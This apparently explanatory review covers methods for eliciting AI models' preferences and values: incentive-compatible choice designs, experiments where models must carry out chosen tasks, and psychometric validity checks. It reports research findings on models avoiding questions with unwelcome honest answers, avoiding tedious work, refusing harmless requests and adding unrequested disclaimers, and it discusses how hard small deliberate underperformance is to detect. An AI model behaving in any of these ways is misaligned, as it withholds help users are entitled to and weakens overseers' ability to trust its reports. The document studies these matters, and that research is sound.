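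Suppose the mug is worth $5 to the buyer and the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $10. A buyer who reports $7 gets the same result as a truthful one unless the price falls between $5 and $7, which happens 20% of the time. In those cases the buyer pays $6 on average for a mug worth $5, so the exaggeration costs 0.2 × $1, or $0.20 on average. Reporting $3 costs just as much, because the buyer misses the bargains between $3 and $5. For a value v, a report r and prices spread evenly over a range of width w that includes both,

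average cost of misreporting = (r − v)² / (2w)

The cost is zero only when the report equals the value, but small errors cost very little. Reporting $5.50, for example, costs the buyer just over one cent.

If people answered truthfully, their reports would not depend on the range of possible prices. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes a growing number of experiments in which reports did depend on this range. One explanation is that the range changes what the item is worth to people at that moment. But in *BDM mechanism design choice impact on valuation elicitation*, Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick (2026) report that raising the highest possible price raised the average price sellers demanded even when the experiment fixed the item's value for them. A change in taste is unlikely to explain this result, so some sellers probably misunderstood the procedure. According to *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak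 Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice*, studies with unrealistically high price limits may have produced biased estimates.

### Answers that might have an effect

A survey about a new park can't sell the park to each respondent. *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions* (Carson and Groves, 2007) uses standard economic theory to predict how people would answer questions in such surveys. In this framework, a question is consequential if respondents think their answers might influence what happens and care about the result. If the answers can't influence anything, every answer serves the respondent equally well, and the theory can't predict which one they will give.

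Attaching real consequences to a question does not always encourage truthful answers. Suppose a city asks residents how much they value a proposed park, builds it if the total is high enough, and charges them nothing. Anyone who wants the park then has a reason to name an enormous sum. A binding yes/no vote on a park that would cost each household $20 encourages more truthful answers, because a household has a reason to vote yes only if it values the park at more than $20.

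The truth remains the best answer even when the answer is unlikely to count. If the researcher carries out only one sale in a hundred, the buyer who reports $7 for the mug still loses something on average. But the average loss falls from 20 cents to a fifth of a cent, which may not be enough to make anyone think carefully.

All these designs give respondents a reason to reveal preferences they already have, so they depend on the respondent caring about the mug, the park or the money. If none of these matters to the respondent, every answer has the same value to them, and the design gives them no reason to choose the true one.

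### What a model could gain or lose

Money is a problematic incentive because a chatbot has nothing to spend it on. A prompt can tell the model that a mug is worth $5 to it and then ask the most it would pay, but an answer of $5 would show only that the model can solve a textbook exercise.

Points in a game have a similar weakness. In the games run by Abels and colleagues, the models had no use for their earnings and may have pursued them only because the prompt set that goal. A researcher who rewards models with points may therefore be measuring how well they follow a prompt.

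The remaining two kinds of consequence are more promising. One is a change in the world, such as a donation to a cause the model favours. The other is what the model itself has to do next.

### Twenty models that had to do what they chose

*AI Revealed Preferences* (August 2026) used the model's next task as the payoff. In each trial, a model saw two options, wrote A or B on the first line of its reply, and then had to carry out the option it chose. The study covered 20 models from ten developers, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

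One experiment offered models a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 80 words alphabetically or sorting 160. Three kinds of task were tedious (sorting words, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke meanings for acronyms). Models generally chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative tasks with the same output length, which the study calls tedium aversion. This aversion was stronger in more capable models, with a correlation of 0.83 among the nine that always reason before answering. Among the nine that never do, the correlation was 0.58 and not statistically significant.

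In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The models avoided questions whose honest answer would probably be unwelcome. Such questions scored 310 Elo points lower, so a model would choose one only about 14% of the time over an otherwise similar question. The study calls this covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids the question never has to flatter the user. But each model labelled the questions itself, so a model that disliked a question for some other reason might both label it as uncomfortable and avoid it.

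The last experiment used descriptions of professional work from 44 occupations. To save money, the researchers cut off each reply after 300 tokens without warning the model. The cutoff doesn't spoil the design, because an incentive depends on what the respondent expects, and the model had no reason to expect that it would be spared most of the work. A more serious problem is that, for some tasks, the researchers promised reference files in the prompt and then told the model to begin without them, which may have suggested that the assignment was not real.

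Position strongly affected some of the choices. The researchers randomised the order of the options and estimated its effect separately, using

log-odds of choosing A = rating of A − rating of B + position effect

Llama 3.3 70B had such a large position effect on the professional tasks that it would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks 257 times as often as the second. If the first task were 100 Elo points more attractive, the model would choose it 99.8% of the time instead of 99.6%. Such a model's choices contain very little information about the tasks. The formula also assumes that position has the same effect in every pair, but Yin and colleagues found that the effect can change direction with the quality of the options. The ratings are more reliable for models with a small position effect, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

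### Task preferences in system cards

Anthropic also reports which tasks its models choose in the system cards it publishes with new models. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes task preferences in Anthropic's assessment of the model's welfare. According to *Task Preferences*, a set of notes on that card, the company compared 3,600 invented tasks in pairs. The best predictors of whether the models would choose a task were its helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty. Mythos Preview favoured difficult tasks more than the other models compared, and it was the first with a statistically significant preference for tasks that involve more autonomy. The card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that the model shows no aversion to tasks presented coldly or contemptuously.

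*AI Revealed Preferences* likewise found that models favour questions where they can be very helpful and avoid those where an answer could do harm. Developers train their models to be helpful and to avoid harm, so these choices may mainly reflect that training. The aversion to tedium is harder to explain this way, since customers want assistants that do tedious work.

A ranking of tasks doesn't show which ones a model would rather not do at all. *Do LLMs have stable preferences* explains that Anthropic dealt with this in the Claude 4 system card by adding an opt-out option and setting its rating at zero. A negative rating then means that the model tends to choose the task less often than opting out.

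In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Claude Opus 4.7 gave "approved answers" when Anthropic asked about its preferences and experiences. Making a model carry out its choices would reveal any difference between such answers and its behaviour. It would not help if training had shaped the choices in the same way as the answers.

### Is the work a cost to the model?

*AI Revealed Preferences* compares its design to incentive-compatible experiments with people, but uses work instead of money as the consequence of a choice. A person who sorts 160 words instead of 80 loses time they could have spent on something more pleasant, whereas a model has no other use for the time. The model chooses by writing a letter at the start of its reply, and the work is the text that follows.

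The models might still behave as if tedious work were something to avoid, but there are other possible explanations. A model has more chances to make a mistake sorting 160 words than sorting 80, while a joke about an acronym can't be wrong in the same way. A model trained to give correct answers might choose the shorter list because it is more likely to get it right. Or it might have learned from human writing that people avoid boring jobs, and choose as a person would.

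A researcher could test whether having to do the work affects the model's choice by offering the same choice in three versions. The model does the chosen task itself in the first, a separate program does it in the second, and nobody does it in the third. If the model favours the short list equally in all three, having to do the work has no effect on its choice. If the preference is much weaker when a separate program does the sorting, the model's choice depends on the work it expects to do. Studies of hypothetical bias in people make this kind of comparison, but the experiments in *AI Revealed Preferences* had no version without the work.

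*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* looks for evidence inside the model instead. It trains a probe, a simple statistical tool, to predict from the model's internal activity which tasks the model will choose. If the model often chooses mathematics, the probe might only be detecting that a task involves mathematics. Researchers can check for this by changing the context so that the model chooses different tasks. The probe's predictions should change too if it tracks how the model evaluates tasks rather than their topic. Even a successful probe would not show that the model loses anything by doing an unattractive task.

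### Promising models what they prefer

A model that cares about an outcome might work harder to bring it about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

The researchers first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 60 giant pandas or enacting a certain policy, and fitted utilities to the choices as Mazeika and colleagues had done. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back from the fitting. The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. For each comparison, the model wrote one text with an outcome from the top third of its own ranking as the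 prize and another with an outcome from the bottom third. Three other models, which did not see the promise, judged which text was better.

Zhou and Ackerman ran the same kind of test with an instruction to try hard, with a flattering description of the writer, and with harmful outcomes such as funding for bioweapons.

| Text being scored | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
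| Preferred outcome | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference for any model on any task. Larger differences in utility did not reliably produce higher win rates either, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not help. The win rates leave out ties, which made up more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and low-ranked outcomes. The data don't rule out a small benefit, since the interval extends to 53.6%, but any benefit is far smaller than the benefit of telling the model to try hard.

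Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model in other settings. Their post about the work, *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, goes further and proposes that researchers assume these models have no desires until there is evidence that they do.

### Why the promises may have failed

The models may not have believed the promises. The competition existed only in the prompt, and a commenter on the post objected that models can probably tell the scenario is fake. The post's author replied that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the quality of the writing, and that the models' written reasoning rarely expressed suspicion. The point about harmful outcomes is only partly convincing, because developers train models to avoid helping with bioweapons, and the mere mention of them could make a model write worse even if it doesn't believe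 anyone will fund them.

The prompts also told the models to "focus solely on the essay topic", or on the project or incident in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman included this instruction to keep the promised prize out of the finished text, but a model could reasonably take it as an instruction to ignore the prize.

Another possibility is that the models were already doing their best, so an incentive could not help. Zhou and Ackerman checked this by comparing texts written for preferred outcomes with the ordinary texts from the test of effort. Texts written under the instruction to try hard had easily beaten those ordinary texts, so there was room to improve, but the texts written for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of their comparisons. Models may already be doing their best on other tasks, since a strong appeal to effort did not raise scores on standard tests of science, mathematics and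 programming.

Preferences might also affect what a model chooses but not how hard it works, which is harder to rule out. A surgeon may prefer some patients to others and still operate on all of them with the same care. Training assistants to help whoever asks could produce a similar separation. If so, the experiment shows that the preferences don't affect writing quality, but it doesn't show that they are absent. The instruction to try hard also differs from an incentive, because models are trained to follow instructions, whereas the promise only gives the model a possible reason to try hard.

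### Choosing an outcome and working for it

A study from the UK AI Security Institute supports the distinction between choice and effort. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five leading models ranked 72 possible donation recipients, then asked the models for donation advice in separate conversations. The rank correlations between the models' preferences and their advice were 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice when the choice involved recipients they ranked low.

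The close match with the advice is not very surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" can both be answered by judging which recipient does more good. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

The models' preferences had much weaker effects on their performance. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes/no questions about short texts and told them that correct answers would help the user win money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the recipient higher, one showed some sign of the opposite, and two showed no clear relation. Even in the model with the strongest positive relation, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred.

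On longer tasks that required tools such as web search, Slama and colleagues found no significant effect, but they probably had too few runs to detect one as small as the effect on the yes/no questions. Each model attempted 53 research tasks and 16 computer security tasks five times for each of ten recipients, five liked and five disliked. If success rates were near 50% and runs were independent, the difference in success rate between liked and disliked recipients would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points on the research tasks and 3.5 on the security tasks.

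Small effects of this kind are also hard to find by reviewing what a model does. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 found no sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). That is some evidence against obvious cases, but a drop of half a percentage point shows up only in an average over thousands of answers.

Betley and colleagues found stronger effects from outcomes mentioned in a prompt. In their task about giraffe spots, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate that sent the donation to the good cause about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. A model that ignored the donation would do so 50% of the time. The giraffe task was about as artificial as the essay competition, so disbelief alone is a poor explanation for why the promises in that competition failed. But in the giraffe task, the estimate itself determines where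 the money goes, so the model doesn't have to do better work to get the good outcome.

In another test, Betley and colleagues asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had rated higher in a separate conversation, so their preferences again affected a choice, this time one that was supposed to be random.

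One exploratory experiment does suggest that a model's preferences affect its effort. Betley and colleagues told three models to send Bitcoin to various recipients with a tool that always failed, and counted how often each model tried before giving up. Models tended to try more times when they had said they would like a donation to that recipient more, with a correlation of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients per model, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so only Claude's clearly is. The model also decides after every failure whether to try again, so the number of attempts may be more like a choice than like the quality of an essay.

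### What carries over to models

Researchers can make a model's choice take effect, just as they can with a person's. This requires only that the model tend to make the same choice when the test is repeated, and it provides evidence about what the model does as well as what it says. A company that lets an agent pick its own tasks needs this evidence, whether or not the agent cares about the tasks. The test choice should resemble the decision the company is interested in, because the results on donation advice would have poorly predicted performance on the yes/no questions.

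Real consequences guarantee truthful answers only if the respondent valued the payoff before the question was asked and believes that the answer affects it. No experiment described here establishes both conditions for a language model. Until one does, a researcher can call the result a choice with consequences but can't claim that the model had an incentive to reveal its true preference.

A researcher could look for such a payoff by adapting the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism so that the model offers work instead of money. The researcher asks the model for the maximum number of words it would sort to get a question of a kind it usually chooses. A program then draws a number between 0 and 200. If the number is no higher than the model's maximum, the model sorts that number of words and gets the question. Otherwise it sorts nothing and gets a less attractive question.

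Naming the true maximum is the model's best answer only if it prefers to avoid sorting and values getting the better question. If both are true, the maximum it names should rise when the researcher offers a more attractive question and stay the same when the researcher raises the upper limit of the program's draw to 400. If the maximum rises with the upper limit instead, the model may be reacting to the numbers in the prompt, much as human sellers ask for more when the highest possible price goes up.

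## Checking that a score means the same for a model as for a person

A model's score may not measure the value the researcher had in mind, even if the model gives the same answers in both orders, with balanced items and with real consequences. Psychologists distinguish reliability, how consistent a score is across measurements, from validity, whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme example of a scoring method that assigns every answer option the same probability, whatever the question. Its results are reliable because they never change, but they contain no information about the model's values.

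Psychologists check validity by comparing different methods, by examining how the items relate to one another, and by predicting behaviour outside the questionnaire.

### Comparing methods

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and correlating all the scores. Scores for the same trait should correlate strongly even when the methods differ (convergent validity), and more strongly than scores for different traits (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these criteria to 56 AI benchmarks.

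Suppose researchers measure honesty and kindness in many models, once with a questionnaire and once with dilemmas. Each score combines the trait, a bias that belongs to the method, and noise. If a share t of the variance comes from the trait and a share m from the method, and all the parts are unrelated, then

correlation of one trait across two methods = t
correlation of two traits within one method = m
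reliability of each score = t + m

With t = 0.60 and m = 0.20, the scores pass:

| | Honesty, questionnaire | Kindness, questionnaire | Honesty, dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness, questionnaire | 0.20 | | |
| Honesty, dilemmas | **0.60** | 0 | |
| Kindness, dilemmas | 0 | **0.60** | 0.20 |

With t = 0.15 and m = 0.65, they fail:

| | Honesty, questionnaire | Kindness, questionnaire | Honesty, dilemmas |
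|---|---|---|---|
| Kindness, questionnaire | 0.65 | | |
| Honesty, dilemmas | **0.15** | 0 | |
| Kindness, dilemmas | 0 | **0.15** | 0.65 |

The reliability is 0.80 in both tables. But in the failing table, a model's questionnaire score for honesty predicts its questionnaire score for kindness much better than it predicts its honesty score in the dilemmas.

Studies that use only one method can't make this comparison. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a rank correlation of 0.47), as psychological theory predicts. However, all the questionnaires used rating scales, so a shared response bias may explain part of the correlation. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) reports good convergent and discriminant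 validity for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, but relies partly on how strongly answers to items on the same scale correlate, and a shared bias can also increase that correlation.

Researchers can compare methods by checking whether they rank a single model's values in the same order. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) did this with five small open models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, and 301 values such as privacy and courage. To get short answers, they had each model choose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and inferred its ranking from the values behind the chosen actions. To get long answers, they asked for 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those based on the model's most preferred values. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and values that appeared earlier on average ranked higher.

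The rankings from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Tuned models were somewhat more consistent than base models. Among the long answers, rankings based on 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than with rankings based on 5.

The order of arguments is a doubtful measure of priorities, because a writer may begin with the most obvious consideration. Nair and Wang also averaged a value's position only over the answers in which it appeared, so a value that appeared in only one answer, but came first there, would rank at the top. The rankings also varied when a model wrote its long answers several times, and that variation alone lowers their correlation with the short answers.

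### Whether the items work in the same way

Measurement invariance means that respondents with the same level of a trait give the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, explain it with a standard model of the answer to item i:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here ξ is the trait, λᵢ is the item's loading (how strongly the answer follows the trait), αᵢ is the expected answer when ξ is zero, and εᵢ is noise.

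Suppose the item "I stay calm under pressure" has an intercept (α) of 3.0 for people and 4.5 for assistants trained to be courteous. A person and an assistant with the same level of the trait would then differ by 1.5 points in their expected scores on the item, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the assistant has more of the trait. If the item's loading (λ) is 0.8 for people and 0 for models, models' answers to it give no information about the trait, even if they are consistent.

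Similar average scores for models and people are weak evidence of invariance. In one large sample, people's average scores on a five-point personality questionnaire lay between 2.89 and 3.66, depending on the trait. Sühr and colleagues note that a model that gives the same answer to every item also scores in this range when half the items are reverse-scored.

Questionnaires can fail this check among people too, so a failure with models does not show that models have no values. *GYROval* (2026) cites an analysis in which a widely used index of emancipative values lacked strict invariance across countries, and describes a dispute over whether that requirement is too demanding. But when a questionnaire fails the check with models, a difference between a model's score and a country's average cannot be read as a difference in the trait.

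The equation also assumes that a trait exists before the question is asked and causes the answers. Comparing methods and predicting behaviour don't require such a trait, only a repeatable tendency.

### Similar averages with different patterns

Suppose half of a population wants religion to play a larger role in society, and half thinks mothers of young children should stay at home. The average answer to each question is the same whether or not these are the same people, but the correlation between the answers is 1 if they are and 0 if the two opinions are unrelated.

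*On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) introduced a measure of such differences called the self-correlation distance. It compares the correlations between all pairs of questions, calculated across people for the human data and across repeated conversations for a model. The distance is based on the square root of the summed squared differences between the two sets of correlations.

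Libovický put 143 questions adapted from the World Values Survey to four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and compared their answers with those of people in six countries. The distance between pairs of human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, while the distance between models and people ranged from about 1.1 to 2.1. The models' answers were often more tightly linked than people's, particularly on national pride and cultural identity.

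How similar the averages appeared depended heavily on the settings. Libovický measured the similarity as a mean squared difference, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and the program drew its words at random, its difference from Americans was 0.022, within the range for pairs of Western countries (0.009 to 0.024). When the program always picked the most probable word, the difference rose to 0.188, well above the 0.069 between Germany and Iran. Despite the similar averages, the first settings also gave Mistral a self-correlation distance of 1.62, far larger than that between any two human populations.

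Some of this rigidity may come from the procedure, because each model answered all the questions in one conversation and could adjust later answers to match earlier ones. Each model's correlations also come from repeated runs of one respondent, not from differences between people. A large distance is therefore weak evidence about a model's own values.

Libovický recommends letting models reason and collecting at least 100 samples. The sample size is sensible for any study, but the reasoning setting should match how people will use the model.

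### Human patterns in simulated respondents

A human-like pattern of correlations doesn't show that a model has human traits. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) gave simulated respondents trait levels that were correlated as they are in people. On new items, the similarity between the models' loadings and the human ones was 0.85 to 0.87, where 1 means the same pattern. Two halves of a human sample reached 0.988. The models reproduced much of the human structure because the researchers had supplied an important part of it.

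Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, also tested simulated respondents, so their results do not describe the models' own values. They gave 61 models profiles of 100 real Lithuanian employees and had the models answer 68 questions about work as those employees. Fourteen were "decision models", which return a probability for each point of a rating scale instead of text. The overall score, from 0 to 1, combined several comparisons with 263 real employees, including how answers were distributed and how items correlated.

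The best language model scored 0.813. A statistical model fitted to the answers of other employees scored 0.824, although it doesn't understand the questions. A second sample of 100 people scored lower than the best language models, which shows that the score can't rank models against people at this sample size. Anyone who reports that a model's answers look human should include both comparisons.

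The audit also shows why researchers should not rely on a single measure. The decision models' average probabilities came closer to the human distributions than their rounded answers did, but 33 of the 47 text-writing models reproduced the correlations between items better than any decision model. Every decision model's probabilities also predicted each individual's answers less accurately than the answer frequencies of other employees did.

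### Predicting behaviour outside the questionnaire

Scores that predict behaviour are useful even if their structure differs from that of human scores. Jung and colleagues compared models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour on related tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women and recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users. The correlations were weak or negative. Models with low sexism scores tended to write letters with more stereotyped language.

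The behavioural measure needs validation as well. Jung and colleagues detected sexism in the letters by counting words associated with gender stereotypes, such as "warm" for women. A model may consistently reject sexist statements and still pick up these word patterns from its training data. The questionnaire would then poorly predict sexism in the letters, but it might still predict how the model answers a direct question about women's rights.

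*AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), an authoritarianism benchmark, compares several methods against the same behaviour. The researchers gave 17 models statements from 15 human questionnaires, first with a rating scale and then with open answers, which other language models judged. They also used 120 scenarios with a choice of actions and 1,000 realistic writing requests on political issues. The table shows how well each method predicted authoritarian content in what 14 models wrote for the realistic requests.

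| Method | Correlation with realistic texts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with rating scale | 0.01 | −0.47 to 0.61 |
| Questionnaire with open answers | 0.65 | 0.02 to 0.91 |
| Scenarios with a choice of actions | 0.56 | −0.05 to 0.86 |

The intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The open answers and the realistic texts are also both free text, and versions of Google's Gemma 4 helped judge both. This shared method may have raised their correlation, as it does in the failing table above. The scenarios needed no judge, so their 0.56 is less likely to be inflated in this way.

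Judges also make mistakes that affect the rates themselves. The panel for the open answers recognised only 38% of the authoritarian responses in a hand-labelled sample and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. Einwiller and colleagues corrected for this with

true rate = (observed rate − 0.03) / (0.38 − 0.03)

An observed rate of 10% therefore implies a true rate of 20%. Without a hand-labelled sample, a researcher can't make this correction.

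### Questionnaires in the training data

Few people have read a questionnaire's scoring manual before they answer the questions, but a language model may have been trained on it, because popular questionnaires and their scoring rules are on the internet. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*.

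The average model showed little sign of remembering the items word for word. When given only a questionnaire's name and an item's number, models produced text with an average similarity of 0.31 to the real item, about the same as a general definition of the trait (0.32). GPT-5, however, scored 0.56 and filled in the missing keyword in 79% of items. Nearly all the models could tell which trait an item measured, with an average score of 0.94 out of 1. When told to aim for a particular score, the best missed it by about 0.1 points per item on a five-point scale, compared with 1.73 for random answers.

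Han and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of strong contamination, but a capable reader can work out that an item about worrying measures neuroticism without having seen the item before. The models in these experiments were also told to reach a target, so the results show what models can do rather than what they do in an ordinary survey. Rewriting the items protects against memorised answers but does not hide what the items measure. A questionnaire score therefore needs support from behaviour that the model is less likely to recognise as a test of the same trait.

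### Items that presuppose a body or a social life

Sühr and colleagues compare giving a model a test designed for humans to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. A reading of zero would not mean that the robot is dead. Test items about health, income or parties raise the same problem for a chatbot.

Researchers can drop such items or reword them, but either choice changes the measurement. Libovický removed questions about income, health and personal experience, and replaced "your life" with "human life" to avoid refusals. A model's answer that family is very important in human life may only be a factual claim about people, so comparing it with a person's answer about their own priorities can mislead.

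In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), researchers instead told models to answer through "functional analogs of human experiences". This leaves open what counts as a model's equivalent of a party, so two models may answer the same question about different things. Across 50 models and 45 questionnaires, the models differed mainly along one dimension, which could be a general assistant character or a response bias. A long list of separate trait scores may therefore give a false impression of detail.

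### Instruments built for models

Another solution is to write items about things models do. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items on behaviours such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five reliable scales, each with a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

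Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate 300 of them. The models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of 0.09 with these ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). Even with the noise in the ratings, a perfect self-description could have reached a correlation of 0.55 to 0.78. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded.

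The most promising scale was verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40, but its interval included zero and it hardly predicted how many words a model wrote. Direct statements and scenario questions about the same behaviours also ranked the models in unrelated orders (the average correlation was −0.07). Human vocabulary therefore can't be the only reason questionnaires predict models' behaviour poorly. But the behavioural test used only 20 prompts, so a broader one might find a closer relation.

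Contreras also used language models as judges. On responsiveness, a broad scale of helpful behaviour, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who validated the scale against the model judges alone would have concluded that it worked.

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, trained a model to identify values in free text instead of relying on self-description. Across 17 models, values that should go together in theory had an average correlation of 0.57 with this method and 0.21 with questionnaires. But the same trained model scores every value, so such correlations can come from what it has learned about how values go together. When they tested the method on 791 blogs written by people, it agreed only very weakly with an established dictionary of value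 words (0.04 to 0.09 for the same value).

The method was also 86% accurate at predicting which models were safer, compared with 57% for questionnaires. But it had an advantage, because the texts it analysed were replies to prompts from the same safety benchmark.

### What a report must state

For a reader to interpret a score, the report has to state:

1. **The model version and the dates of testing.** A result for one release may not hold for the next.
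2. **The way of access.** This includes the provider, the client, the system prompt, and the temperature and reasoning settings. Won and colleagues found that the client alone could make a model look neutral.
3. **The full prompts and scoring rules.** Readers need the wording and order of the items, any changes to the original questionnaire, and whether items shared a conversation. They also need to know how replies became scores and how often any judge was wrong.
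4. **All exclusions and the reasons for them.** Contreras decided before collecting data to exclude any model that refused more than 40% of the items, and none did. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė left out a model that had completed only 46 of 100 simulated respondents after eight hours, because they required at least 90.
5. **The uncertainty and what it covers.** An interval may allow for different runs, wordings, items or models. Contreras collected 258,097 answers, but the correlations with behaviour rest on 25 models.
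6. **The evidence of validity for the intended use.** A comparison with people needs evidence that the items work in the same way for both, and a prediction needs a test on behaviour. Without such evidence, the researcher can report how the model answered these items but should not name a trait.
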